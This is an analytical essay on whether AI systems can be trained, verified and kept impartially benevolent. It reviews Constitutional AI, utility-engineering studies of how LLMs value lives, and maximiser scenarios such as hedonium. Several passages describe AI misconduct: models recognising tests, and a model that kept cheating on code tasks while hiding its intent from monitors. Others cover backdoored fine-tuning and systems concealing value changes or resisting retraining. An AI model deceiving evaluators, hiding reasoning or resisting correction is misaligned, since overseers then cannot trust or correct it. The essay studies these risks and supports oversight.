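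MIRI's point about pursuing a goal applies to both targets, even though impartial benevolence is a shorter principle. If engineers reward a model for giving answers that people approve of, a model that cares equally about everyone will earn the same rewards in most conversations as one that only tries to please its user, because their answers will be the same. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat an old story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network seemed to work, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one.

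To train impartial benevolence, engineers would need cases in which it conflicts with other motives, such as a choice between the user's child and a stranger's. But most raters would probably prefer the answer that favors the user's child, so the engineers would need feedback based on a written principle rather than on raters' preferences.

### Training a model on one principle

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have tried something close to this. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a language model could learn to behave well from the single instruction to do what is best for humanity. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which one model gives another feedback based on written principles:

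1. A model writes questions designed to bring out a bad trait, such as a desire for power.
2. Another model writes two answers to each question.
3. A third model reads a principle and chooses the answer that fits it better.
4. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
5. They then train an assistant by reinforcement learning to give answers that score highly.

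The researchers trained one preference model with specific principles against five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on an identity of its own. They trained another with principles about the good of humanity, using 97,706 questions. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers then tested both on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, where each question had harmless and risky answers.

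The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones for some traits and reasonably well for most. Its worst result was on insistence on an identity, where the model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did surprisingly well on ordinary harmful content. On 500 comparisons on which human judges had agreed, it outperformed a model trained on people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

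The general principle was effective against the nine traits at 175 billion parameters but not at 52 billion. This fits the idea that a short instruction is enough only if the recipient already knows a lot. It also suggests that today's more capable models would apply such a principle better, but it doesn't suggest they would interpret it as its author meant.

An assistant trained with the general principle alone became evasive after about 250 steps. Adding human feedback on helpfulness prevented this. The resulting assistant was as helpful as one trained with a longer list of principles against ordinary harms, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed less desire for power or survival.

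These results are good evidence that a short principle can change how a model talks, but weaker evidence about impartial benevolence. The "single principle" was a set of nine, and the researchers picked one at random for each comparison. Four of the nine are about which answer is less threatening, risky or harmful to humanity, so a model could satisfy them just by being cautious. None mentions animals or requires that everyone's welfare count equally. The five specific traits also influenced the training indirectly, because the model that wrote the questions worked from examples about them.

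The trained assistant's answers also show how it interpreted the principle. When someone asked whether it had a right to its own identity, it answered that AI systems are tools and that humans should be in control. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants", it declined to give an opinion because people should decide such issues. The words "best for humanity" don't require an AI to behave this way, though it may be sensible. An agent that aimed directly at the best outcome would have asked which answer would do people the most good. Kundu and colleagues warn that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model, and they found that detailed principles gave finer control over specific harms.

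### General and specific principles since 2023

Later researchers have compared general and specific principles for robots. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test robot behaviour, treats the one-line instruction "Do what is best for humanity" and Anthropic's nine principles as separate constitutions.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared constitutions ranging from very short to very long. They put each constitution in the model's prompt instead of training the model on it. They then measured how often the model agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable, such as telling a robot to put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. Many of the test questions came from hospital injury reports and from images of ordinary homes and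 offices that a model had edited to add a hazard.

The best constitution, which a model generated from examples of undesirable situations, reached 84.3 per cent agreement, higher than any written by people. The researchers also devised an automatic amendment method, which raised one constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The amendments tended to make the rules more general, so generality can help if it comes from correcting specific rules against difficult cases.

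Sermanet and colleagues also noted that very short constitutions depend more on the underlying model having good intentions. A long, over-prescriptive constitution held up better when the model was adversarial or compromised. This is a serious problem for the idea that a short principle is a safe one, because the principle works best in a model that already has good intentions. However, the test is limited because it measures agreement with ordinary human judgements, so a strictly impartial robot might score badly because of its impartiality.

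Long lists of principles may include unnecessary ones. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to select 15 principles for training from 58 that Anthropic had written. The 15 included "Benevolent Intent" and "Humanity First", but also "Universal Equality Rights", "Vital Freedoms" and four principles about cultural sensitivity. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies' models should behave, also contain many values and rules that are not all derived from one principle.

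### Would it be easier to make an AI care about all sentient beings?

Kundu and colleagues credit Sutskever with a similar idea, that "AI should love humanity". In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aspire to build an AI that robustly cares about sentient life, and that this might be easier than building one that cares about human life alone.

His reason is that the AI will itself be sentient. He thinks human empathy, including our limited empathy for animals, arises because we model others with the same brain circuits we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way. An AI might develop concern for other sentient beings in the same way.

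The argument fails if AI systems are not sentient. Even if they are, modelling another mind is not the same as caring about it, since a good con artist also understands how his victims feel. If empathy does come from modelling others on oneself, it will probably be strongest for those most like oneself, as it is in humans. An AI with the same tendency might care most about other AIs, which would be a new form of partiality.

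Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions, so concern for sentient life may be a poor criterion if the aim is to keep humans in control. With 8 billion people and a trillion AIs of equal welfare, humans would get less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. Someone who accepts impartial benevolence would not see the small human share as a flaw in the principle, but she would have to tell everyone else that the principle could give humans so little weight.

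"Sentient" is also harder to specify than "human". A machine can identify a human by appearance or DNA, but scientists have no agreed test for sentience. A contributor to the discussion of *Not understanding sentience is a significant x-risk* worries about what would happen if people mistakenly decided that a type of AI was sentient and trained powerful agents to maximise its welfare. If such AIs seemed easy to multiply or make happy, the agents would have reason to favour them over people, even though the AIs felt nothing.

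Sutskever himself told Patel that "we might not like the results" if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal such as care for sentient life. He would like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but he isn't sure how to achieve it.

It may be possible to make a system safe without settling what it should ultimately promote. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motives that matter most for safety are those that lead an AI to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. These motives concern actions rather than long-term outcomes, and they need not closely resemble human motives. An engineer without a theory of welfare could train a system to refuse to deceive its overseers or to copy itself without permission. She would still have to make sure that it recognised such actions in every dangerous situation it met.

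## Can one verify that a system is impartially benevolent, and would it stay so?

Engineers who had trained a system to act on impartial benevolence would need to check that they had succeeded. They could test its impartiality directly by swapping the people a choice affects and seeing whether the system chooses differently.

### Swapping the people affected

Suppose a hospital asks a system which of two patients should receive the last course of a drug. One is the director's brother, who would gain 10 years of life. The other is a stranger, who would gain 12. If all the years are equally good and nobody else is affected, an impartially benevolent system chooses the stranger. If engineers then swap the two benefits, the system should choose the brother.

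In the first case the brother would gain 10 years and the stranger 12, and the swap reverses these benefits. A system that counts each of the brother's years as 1.5 chooses him both times, by 15 to 12 and then by 18 to 10, so the swap reveals its bias. A system that counts each of his years as 1.1 chooses the stranger by 12 to 11 and then the brother by 13.2 to 10, as an impartial system would. The swap reveals a bias only if the weight on the brother's years is greater than the ratio of the two benefits, which is 1.2 here.

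To measure a smaller bias, the engineers can hold the brother's benefit at 10 years and raise the stranger's until the system changes its choice. If it changes at 11 years, it treats one of the brother's years as worth 1.1 of the stranger's. For an impartial system, this ratio should be 1.

A system can pass the swap test without being benevolent. A system that always gave the drug to the patient who would gain *less* from it would choose the brother in one case and the stranger in the other, regardless of who they were. A system that tossed a coin would also show no favouritism over many trials. The engineers therefore need a second test that keeps the patients the same and varies the benefits, to see whether the system prefers more good to less. A system that cares only about its overseers' approval could still pass both tests.

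It is also difficult to swap identities without changing anything else. If the director's brother is a surgeon, saving him may save his future patients, and an impartial system could favour him for their sake. A similar problem arises in interpreting *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), which compares the prices language models put on people's time in different countries with each country's GDP, adjusted for purchasing power. The paper reports systematic geographic patterns but notes that the models' answers need not follow GDP. An impartial system might offer more dollars for an hour's work in Switzerland than in Kenya because wages are higher there, without giving Swiss people's interests more weight.

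Swaps between species are harder still. If a system saves a person instead of a chicken, it may be favouring its makers' species or correctly judging that the person has more welfare to lose. The engineers can't tell which without a way to compare welfare between different kinds of mind.

### How language models trade lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured exchange rates of this kind in large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which they preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each selected pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour one letter.

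They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

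In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted in this way predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. So the choices of capable models have a definite structure, at least when elicited in this way.

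To find exchange rates, the researchers asked about different numbers of the same good, such as 10 or 1,000 lives saved in a given country. They fitted a curve for each good X:

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, then N lives in the first are worth M lives in the second when M/N = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). On these figures, GPT-4o's implied exchange rate is roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The model valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. An engineer therefore can't verify a model's impartiality just by asking it.

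The logarithmic curve also raises a question about a model's benevolence, because it assigns no more added utility to saving 200 people instead of 100 than to saving two instead of one. An agent that gave each life equal weight would value the first improvement a hundred times as much. But the fitted utilities depend on how consistently the model chooses, so the curve may partly reflect how well the model distinguishes large numbers rather than how much it values the lives saved.

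### How much do the numbers mean?

The formula for exchange rates magnifies small differences in utility. A gap of 0.7a between two countries' utilities gives a rate of two to one, and a gap of 2.3a gives ten to one. A modest change in how a model interprets the question can therefore change the rate a lot.

One critic reran the experiment with the released code and found such a change. The original question might offer a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims from a terminal illness, without saying that the other group would die. A model could take this as a question about which news it would rather hear. The critic rewrote the options to say who would be saved and who would die, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

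Mazeika replied that he and his colleagues had intended to ask about news. But this makes it harder to interpret the results as the values of lives, as the paper describes them. News that doctors have saved somebody in a poor country may give a model more information about the state of the world than news of the same event in a rich one.

Others have repeated the measurements, including Arctotherium, who used a similar method in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*. An introduction to that post cites an even larger disparity from the original work, about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. A commenter on the post quotes Mazeika's remark that the rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, and concludes that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models. The remark doesn't support that strong a conclusion, and even if the conclusion were true, it would not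 reassure anyone who used a model to make quick decisions.

Another criticism is that the models were forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that researchers' methods produce many of the preferences they find in models. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Forcing a choice could turn a tie into an apparent preference. It is harder to see how it could produce a rate of ten to one, because a model that valued lives equally would prefer saving nine people to saving one.

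Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording affected their results by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities hardly changed. But these checks only altered how the question was presented or put irrelevant material before it, without giving the model a different task.

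*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models' preferences between outcomes changed with context. It compared the choices the models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script with those they made when asked without a writing task. The study covered 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each model. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, and curing a disease still ranked above receiving a dollar. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable.

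Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied far more, though a ratio can become enormous just because its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers compared lives with a fixed sum of money, the rate still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

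One of the changes is directly relevant to an AI's concern for itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. An engineer who asked the question without any context would have missed this.

Trhlik and colleagues don't establish whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what a user wanted to read. This matters less for verification than one might expect, because a system that acts on such predictions can cause the same harm. Still, the results make any single exchange rate a poor measure of a model's values. They don't show that the models are impartial, since no context produced consistently equal treatment.

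A better test would compare the effect of a swap with the effect of rewording the question. *Framing Matters* (2026) provides a benchmark for rewording. It presents moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal judgments and conflicts between personal roles in several ways, keeping the facts and options the same, and measures how often a model's decision changes. Suppose a model reverses 20 per cent of its decisions when engineers swap the patients' nationalities, and 20 per cent when they only rearrange the sentences. The swap would then give no evidence of bias, but the model's decisions would be too unsteady to call impartial.

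### Beneficence without sacrifice

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures impartial benevolence more directly than the trolley problem does. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scale, which asks people how far they agree with nine moral statements. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether people must give a spare kidney to a stranger who needs one. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. The two scores are only weakly related in the general population, so people who are willing to push a stranger off a footbridge to save others are often not especially willing to give away a kidney.

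Marraffini and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale for language models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. Most of the 15 models they tested strongly favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, which set them apart from both ordinary people and convinced utilitarians.

These scores suggest that the models had learned a generous version of ordinary morality. A system whose *only* principle was impartial benevolence would also approve of instrumental harm whenever the good outweighed the harm, including any side effects. So an engineer who wants to instil only that principle should be suspicious of a model that scores high on the first part and low on the second. Either the model has other principles, or it is concealing a willingness to kill because admitting it would keep its makers from deploying it.

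Newer results show that models' moral judgements depend on how a question is worded and whether they answer alone or in a group. GPT-4o gives utilitarian answers to trolley problems 99 per cent of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible…?" instead of "Should I…?" A model may decline to recommend pushing someone and still judge it permissible. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with models that discussed them in groups of two or three. The groups found harm more acceptable when helping others required directly harming someone. A system that scores low on instrumental harm when tested alone could therefore become more willing to inflict it in a group.

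Scoring the models' arguments introduces further error. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* used models to rate how utilitarian each argument was, and compared a sample of those ratings with ratings from 112 Americans. The correlation was 0.58, so the human ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' ratings.

### Tests that a system can recognise

All these methods assume that a system would make the same choice if the choice were real. A system that could recognise tests might treat strangers equally in them and favour its owner afterwards. Swap tests are easy to recognise, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory asks a system to choose between 600 Christians and 500 Muslims by answering with a single letter.

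Models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of both. The best models told them apart much better than chance, though less well than people. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a system that couldn't tell the difference, although this doesn't establish that any model behaved better because it recognised a test.

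Engineers could read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If it wrote that the question looked like a bias test and that it should choose evenly for that reason, they would know not to trust the result. But training can remove such evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention. Such evidence would also be harder to find if the model's reasoning became shorter or harder to read, even without a penalty.

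One could also look inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs called linear probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In large models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the model's choices. But the probes learned from those same choices, so they might not reveal a hidden preference. If a model answered strategically during the tests, the probes would learn to predict its strategic answers.

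The engineers can still make deception harder by hiding swaps in realistic work, such as sorting insurance claims or scheduling operations, and changing only a name or a nationality among thousands of real cases. The results would be much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but only about decisions like the ones tested. Impartial benevolence is meant for systems that may face choices nobody has faced before.

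### Would an AI keep the principle if it thought about it?

Even if engineers could verify a system's values today, they would still want to know whether those values would last. Supporters of impartial benevolence have a reason to expect that it would. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that reason leads people to the principle, a system that reasons better than we do should become surer of it. Prejudices would be less stable, because reflection would expose where they came from.

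Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. This gives grounds for doubting that intelligence alone would make a system benevolent. The argument is compatible with moral realism. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system could be very good at planning and lack whatever else such understanding requires.

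Another argument for stability applies whether or not the principle is true. A system is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It would help preserve impartial benevolence, but it would equally help preserve a goal of counting grains of sand, or a slightly wrong definition of welfare.

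Bostrom also describes circumstances in which a system might change its own goals, and two of them matter here:

- *Storage costs.* If part of a goal is expensive to store or process and will hardly ever affect a decision, the system has a reason to delete it. A long list of values is more exposed to this than a single principle, which is a real advantage for impartial benevolence. But the system might also save effort by simplifying its account of welfare, perhaps by dropping rare kinds of mind.
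- *Trust.* Other agents may refuse to deal with a system whose promises they can't rely on. The system might then make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify that it had done so. It would have given up pure impartial benevolence for reasons that impartial benevolence supplied.

Some evidence suggests that language models prefer to keep their values. Mazeika and colleagues described futures to models in which one of the model's preferences had reversed, and measured how much the model disliked each future. Larger models tended to be more opposed to changes in their strongest preferences. The study measured stated preferences, which the researchers say do not show that present models actively resist retraining. But a system that protects its values from drift may also protect them from correction, and its designers need to be able to correct their mistakes.

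### Could debunking change the system's values?

A capable AI will come across the argument that leads designers to impartial benevolence, and that argument could change its mind. Dale and Saad examine what might happen then.

Dale and Saad doubt that designers could keep debunking arguments away from the system, because the premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a system that couldn't follow this sort of reasoning would probably reason badly about other matters too. Hiding the arguments could also backfire. If the system noticed the gap, it might infer that people would only hide arguments that gave it good reason to change its values.

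A system that never encountered these arguments in training might encounter them in use. It could pass every test and then change its values once it could act on them. If it understood how its makers had trained it, it would also have a reason to hide the change, since they might retrain it if they found out.

Training the system to respond well to debunking arguments also has risks. The designers would have to show it some arguments it should accept and others it should reject, and it might draw the wrong lesson. Dale and Saad's worry about friends and family applies here, because if the system learned to reject prejudice in favour of our own species on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts, it might reject everything else that comes from those instincts. Testers who disagree about ethics could also disagree about whether such a change was a mistake.

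The system might also choose which arguments to consider. Dale and Saad imagine one that would like its values to be easier to satisfy. If it knew that debunking arguments could change its values, it could look for those that would change them in that direction, as a person who wants to give up a demanding religion might read only its critics. Each step might look reasonable, but the system could end up with values its designers would never have allowed.

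Impartial benevolence is vulnerable to motivated reasoning because it leaves many questions open, such as which beings can suffer. A system that found suffering hard to reduce could look for arguments that certain animals do not suffer. It would still describe itself as giving everyone's welfare equal weight, and a swap test on human patients would not reveal the problem.

The system could apply debunking arguments to its own values, which came from people who are products of evolution and who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child who turns against a strict religious or political upbringing. The problem is worse if the designers chose impartial benevolence partly because it was easy to specify. An easily specified moral principle is not evidently more likely to be true, so the system could reason that it would have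 been trained to believe the principle whether or not it was true.

The system could answer that it had since examined the principle and found it self-evident, but its training might have produced that impression too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust the intuition in humans because natural selection should have worked against it. That reason doesn't apply to a machine whose makers rewarded it for having the intuition.

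A system that applied evolutionary debunking consistently might also reject more beliefs than its designers did. Kahane's dilemma applies to machines too. If a system rejected every belief with an evolutionary explanation, it could remain committed to everyone's welfare but become indifferent to pain. To prevent this, the designers would have to train it to make an exception for the belief that pain is bad. A capable system could challenge that exception because a parent's belief about her children also has an evolutionary explanation but was not protected.

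### The case for changing too little

Dale and Saad think a system that changes its values too little is safer than one that changes them too much. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can outgrow most of her mistakes but must not adopt a goal that will destroy her whole future.

Suppose a correct change to an AI's values would bring a gain of 1 and an incorrect one a loss of 100. The system should make the change only if the probability that it is correct is more than 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If overseers could reverse a mistaken change early enough to limit the loss to 1, any probability above one half would be enough. Being able to correct a system therefore reduces how certain anyone has to be before changing its values.

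The obvious objection is that present values may already be doing enormous harm. If people are badly wrong about animals, a system that refuses to reconsider its values will help them stay wrong. Dale and Saad can reply that the system should stay corrigible, so that people can change its values once they understand more. This is a good reply if people do come to understand more and nobody makes the system's values permanent first.

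They advise AI systems not to make large changes on the basis of a disputed argument. The same advice applies to the designers, because replacing ordinary human values with impartial benevolence is such a change. If a machine should need 99 per cent confidence to make it, the engineers should need nearly as much to make it for the machine.

Dale and Saad suggest training systems to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. They think the usual training methods would be inadequate alone. Experts disagree about debunking arguments, so there is no agreed set of good responses for a system to imitate. Training a system on the reactions of people who have never studied the subject would also be unwise. Teaching a system to stop and ask for approval is easier than teaching it the right response to these arguments.

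Corrigibility may be difficult to combine with impartial benevolence. If overseers want to retrain an impartially benevolent system to give extra weight to humans, the system has a reason to resist, because the change would make the world worse by its own standards. Designers can punish resistance in training, but Dale and Saad warn that this rewards a system for resisting in ways the designers cannot detect. A system might defer willingly if it believed its overseers were more likely to be right than it was, but that reason would weaken as it became more confident in its own judgement.

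### Drift under further training

Values can also change without any argument. Companies often give a finished model further training, called fine-tuning, to adapt it to a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code that had hidden security flaws but never mentioned ethics. Afterwards, when asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to a set of questions the researchers selected were misaligned.

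Similar training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. Without that stated purpose, the model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly harm its users, and not just a way of writing code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger phrase was present, so a swap test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

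Later work suggests that such changes can be reversed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, resembling a "toxic persona", that strongly predicted the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment. This is encouraging for engineers who notice the drift, but it also confirms that a little training can move a model's values in either direction.

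Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's values. For each question, they simulated a citizens' assembly by asking a language model to answer as six Americans with different backgrounds. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the assembly's votes. After two passes through about 10,000 questions, its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Engineers could use the same method to bring exchange rates closer to 1, but later fine-tuning could move them away again, perhaps unintentionally.

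Whether a single principle would be steadier than many depends partly on whether values fail independently. Suppose a system has three separate restraints against seriously harming people, and further training has a 10 per cent chance of destroying each. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a system with a single restraint. Emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt that they are independent, because training on insecure code affected much more than the model's attitude to code. If values tend to fail together, the chance of losing all three is higher than one in a thousand, and having several gives less protection.

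A single principle could be easier to monitor, since engineers would have only one thing to check. But the easiest part of impartial benevolence to check is whether the system gives everyone's welfare equal weight, and drift could change what the system counts as welfare without affecting that. A system with no other values would then pursue the altered goal as faithfully as the original. One that had also learned to keep its promises, obey the law and ask before acting might still hold back, unless the training that caused the drift had damaged those habits too.

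## What would a system do if it maximised total welfare as hard as it could?

Suppose engineers build a system whose only goal is to maximise total welfare, and it becomes powerful enough to use the world's resources in almost any way. This could go wrong in two ways. Even if the goal is exactly what the engineers meant, the best way to achieve it could leave no room for people. If the engineers mismeasured welfare slightly, the system could fill the world with something that scores well but has little value. Better measurement would help only with the second problem.

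### When the goal is exactly what the engineers meant

Suppose the system controls 100 units of resources. One unit can support human lives containing 1 unit of pleasure, or it can produce 50 units of pleasure as hedonium, matter arranged for nothing but pleasure. If the system devotes x units to human lives, total pleasure is

x + 50(100 − x) = 5,000 − 49x.

Every unit that goes to people lowers the total by 49, so the total is greatest when x = 0. Total welfare is 5,000 in a world without people and 100 in a world without hedonium. The figure of 50 is invented, but the system would still give people nothing if hedonium yielded any figure above 1, even 1.01. This is because a sloping straight line over a fixed range is highest at one end, which economists call a corner solution.

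The line is straight partly because the goal counts the five-thousandth unit of pleasure as much as the first, so the system never has enough pleasure for other things to become more important. The example also assumes that making hedonium takes no more resources at the end than at the beginning. If it did take more, the system would start supporting people only when another unit of resources made into hedonium would yield less than 1 unit of pleasure.

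Most people's values don't have this shape. Suppose friendship is valuable for its own sake, each unit of resources devoted to people produces 1 unit of it, and hedonium produces none. The best division then depends on how the two goods combine:

| What the system maximises | Best number of units for people |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0 |
| The logarithm of pleasure | 0 |
| Pleasure + 10 × friendship | 0 |
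| √pleasure + √friendship | about 2 |
| ln(pleasure) + ln(friendship) | about 51 |

If the system simply adds the two goods together, recognising friendship does not help people unless it counts for more than 49 times as much as pleasure, and then the system makes no hedonium at all. People and hedonium coexist only in the last two rows, where each good matters less the more of it there already is. The split can still be very uneven, since the square-root rule leaves people only 2 per cent of the resources. Diminishing returns to the *total* make no difference, because the logarithm of pleasure is highest wherever pleasure is highest.

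Some philosophers would give priority to those who are worse off, so that extra pleasure counts for less in a life that already contains a lot. The system would still go to an extreme, because it could make more minds instead of happier ones, and a million identical minds count for a million times as much as one.

### Bostrom's scenario

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI told to do whatever is morally right. He suggests that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, perhaps by building enormous computers to run pleasurable experiences. Simulating existing people's brains would not be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

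The AI in this scenario would have reason to eliminate people even if it felt no hostility towards them, because they use matter and energy that could produce more pleasure in another form. Sparing them would reduce the total pleasure it could create with billions of galaxies by only a tiny fraction, and Bostrom would rather set some space aside for them. But a strict maximiser accepts no loss, however small, without a larger gain in return. It would keep people alive while they were useful and replace them once it had something better.

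Bostrom also suggests that the AI might simulate only the circuits that produce pleasure, without memory, perception or language. It could simulate those circuits coarsely, replace repeated calculations with stored answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. It might also find that running one very pleasant moment over and over takes less computation than simulating the life that would normally lead up to it.

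The word "hedonium" is slightly older than the book. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces it to a 2012 essay by the philosopher Carl Shulman, who also defined "dolorium", the arrangement of resources that produces the most pain.

### How much more welfare could other minds have?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to expect a large gap between human lives and the most efficient alternative. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "utility monster" gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could resemble it, including these:

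- *Cost of living.* A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 months of life instead of one.
- *Reproduction.* Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a few digital minds could become a huge population within a human lifetime.
- *The balance of pleasure and pain.* Boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, because evolution used pleasure to steer behaviour and not to make us happy. Engineers could leave those mechanisms out.
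- *The intensity of pleasure.* A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal can gain it as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designed mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

These advantages don't all multiply. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, but running a mind faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, at low speeds, doubling a mind's speed would roughly double its hardware cost, so a faster mind would have more experience each year but not much more per computer.

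The size of the minds matters too. Suppose a mind that costs k units to run has welfare kᵃ. With R units of resources, the system can run R/k such minds, with a total welfare of

(R/k) × kᵃ = R × kᵃ⁻¹.

If a is less than 1, this total rises as the minds get smaller, so the system should make vast numbers of tiny minds. If a is greater than 1, it should make one giant mind. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between size and welfare changed at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be an odd coincidence.

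Replacing hedonism with another theory of welfare doesn't avoid the problem. If welfare is getting what one wants, engineers could design minds whose only desire was already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. If it includes knowledge, achievement and friendship, digital minds could learn more, complete longer projects and keep more friends than any human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that on many popular theories of welfare, resources would produce far more welfare in digital minds than in people. If such minds already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

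*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper conflates two claims, that a digital mind might gain more from resources than any person could and that digital minds might outweigh people merely because there are so many of them. The criticism is fair, and the distinction matters to anyone who thinks that many small benefits cannot together outweigh one person's life, but it makes no difference to a system that compares only totals.

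More basically, computers may not be able to feel anything. If they can't, a system that knew this would not build digital hedonium. But it would still look for the living tissue that produced the most pleasure per unit of resources, and that tissue is unlikely to take the form of a human body.

### A world with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a bleaker variant of Bostrom's scenario, in which every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Each one then lowers total welfare, so the highest possible total is zero, in a world with no sentient beings. An AI that maximised total welfare and discovered this would try to exterminate them all.

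Häggström, like many people, reports being mostly happy, but he sees no reason why evolution couldn't have given us highly delusional views about our own happiness. Someone who relies on debunking arguments can't easily dismiss this possibility. The belief that life is worth living has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since creatures that held it would have been more likely to go on living and reproducing.

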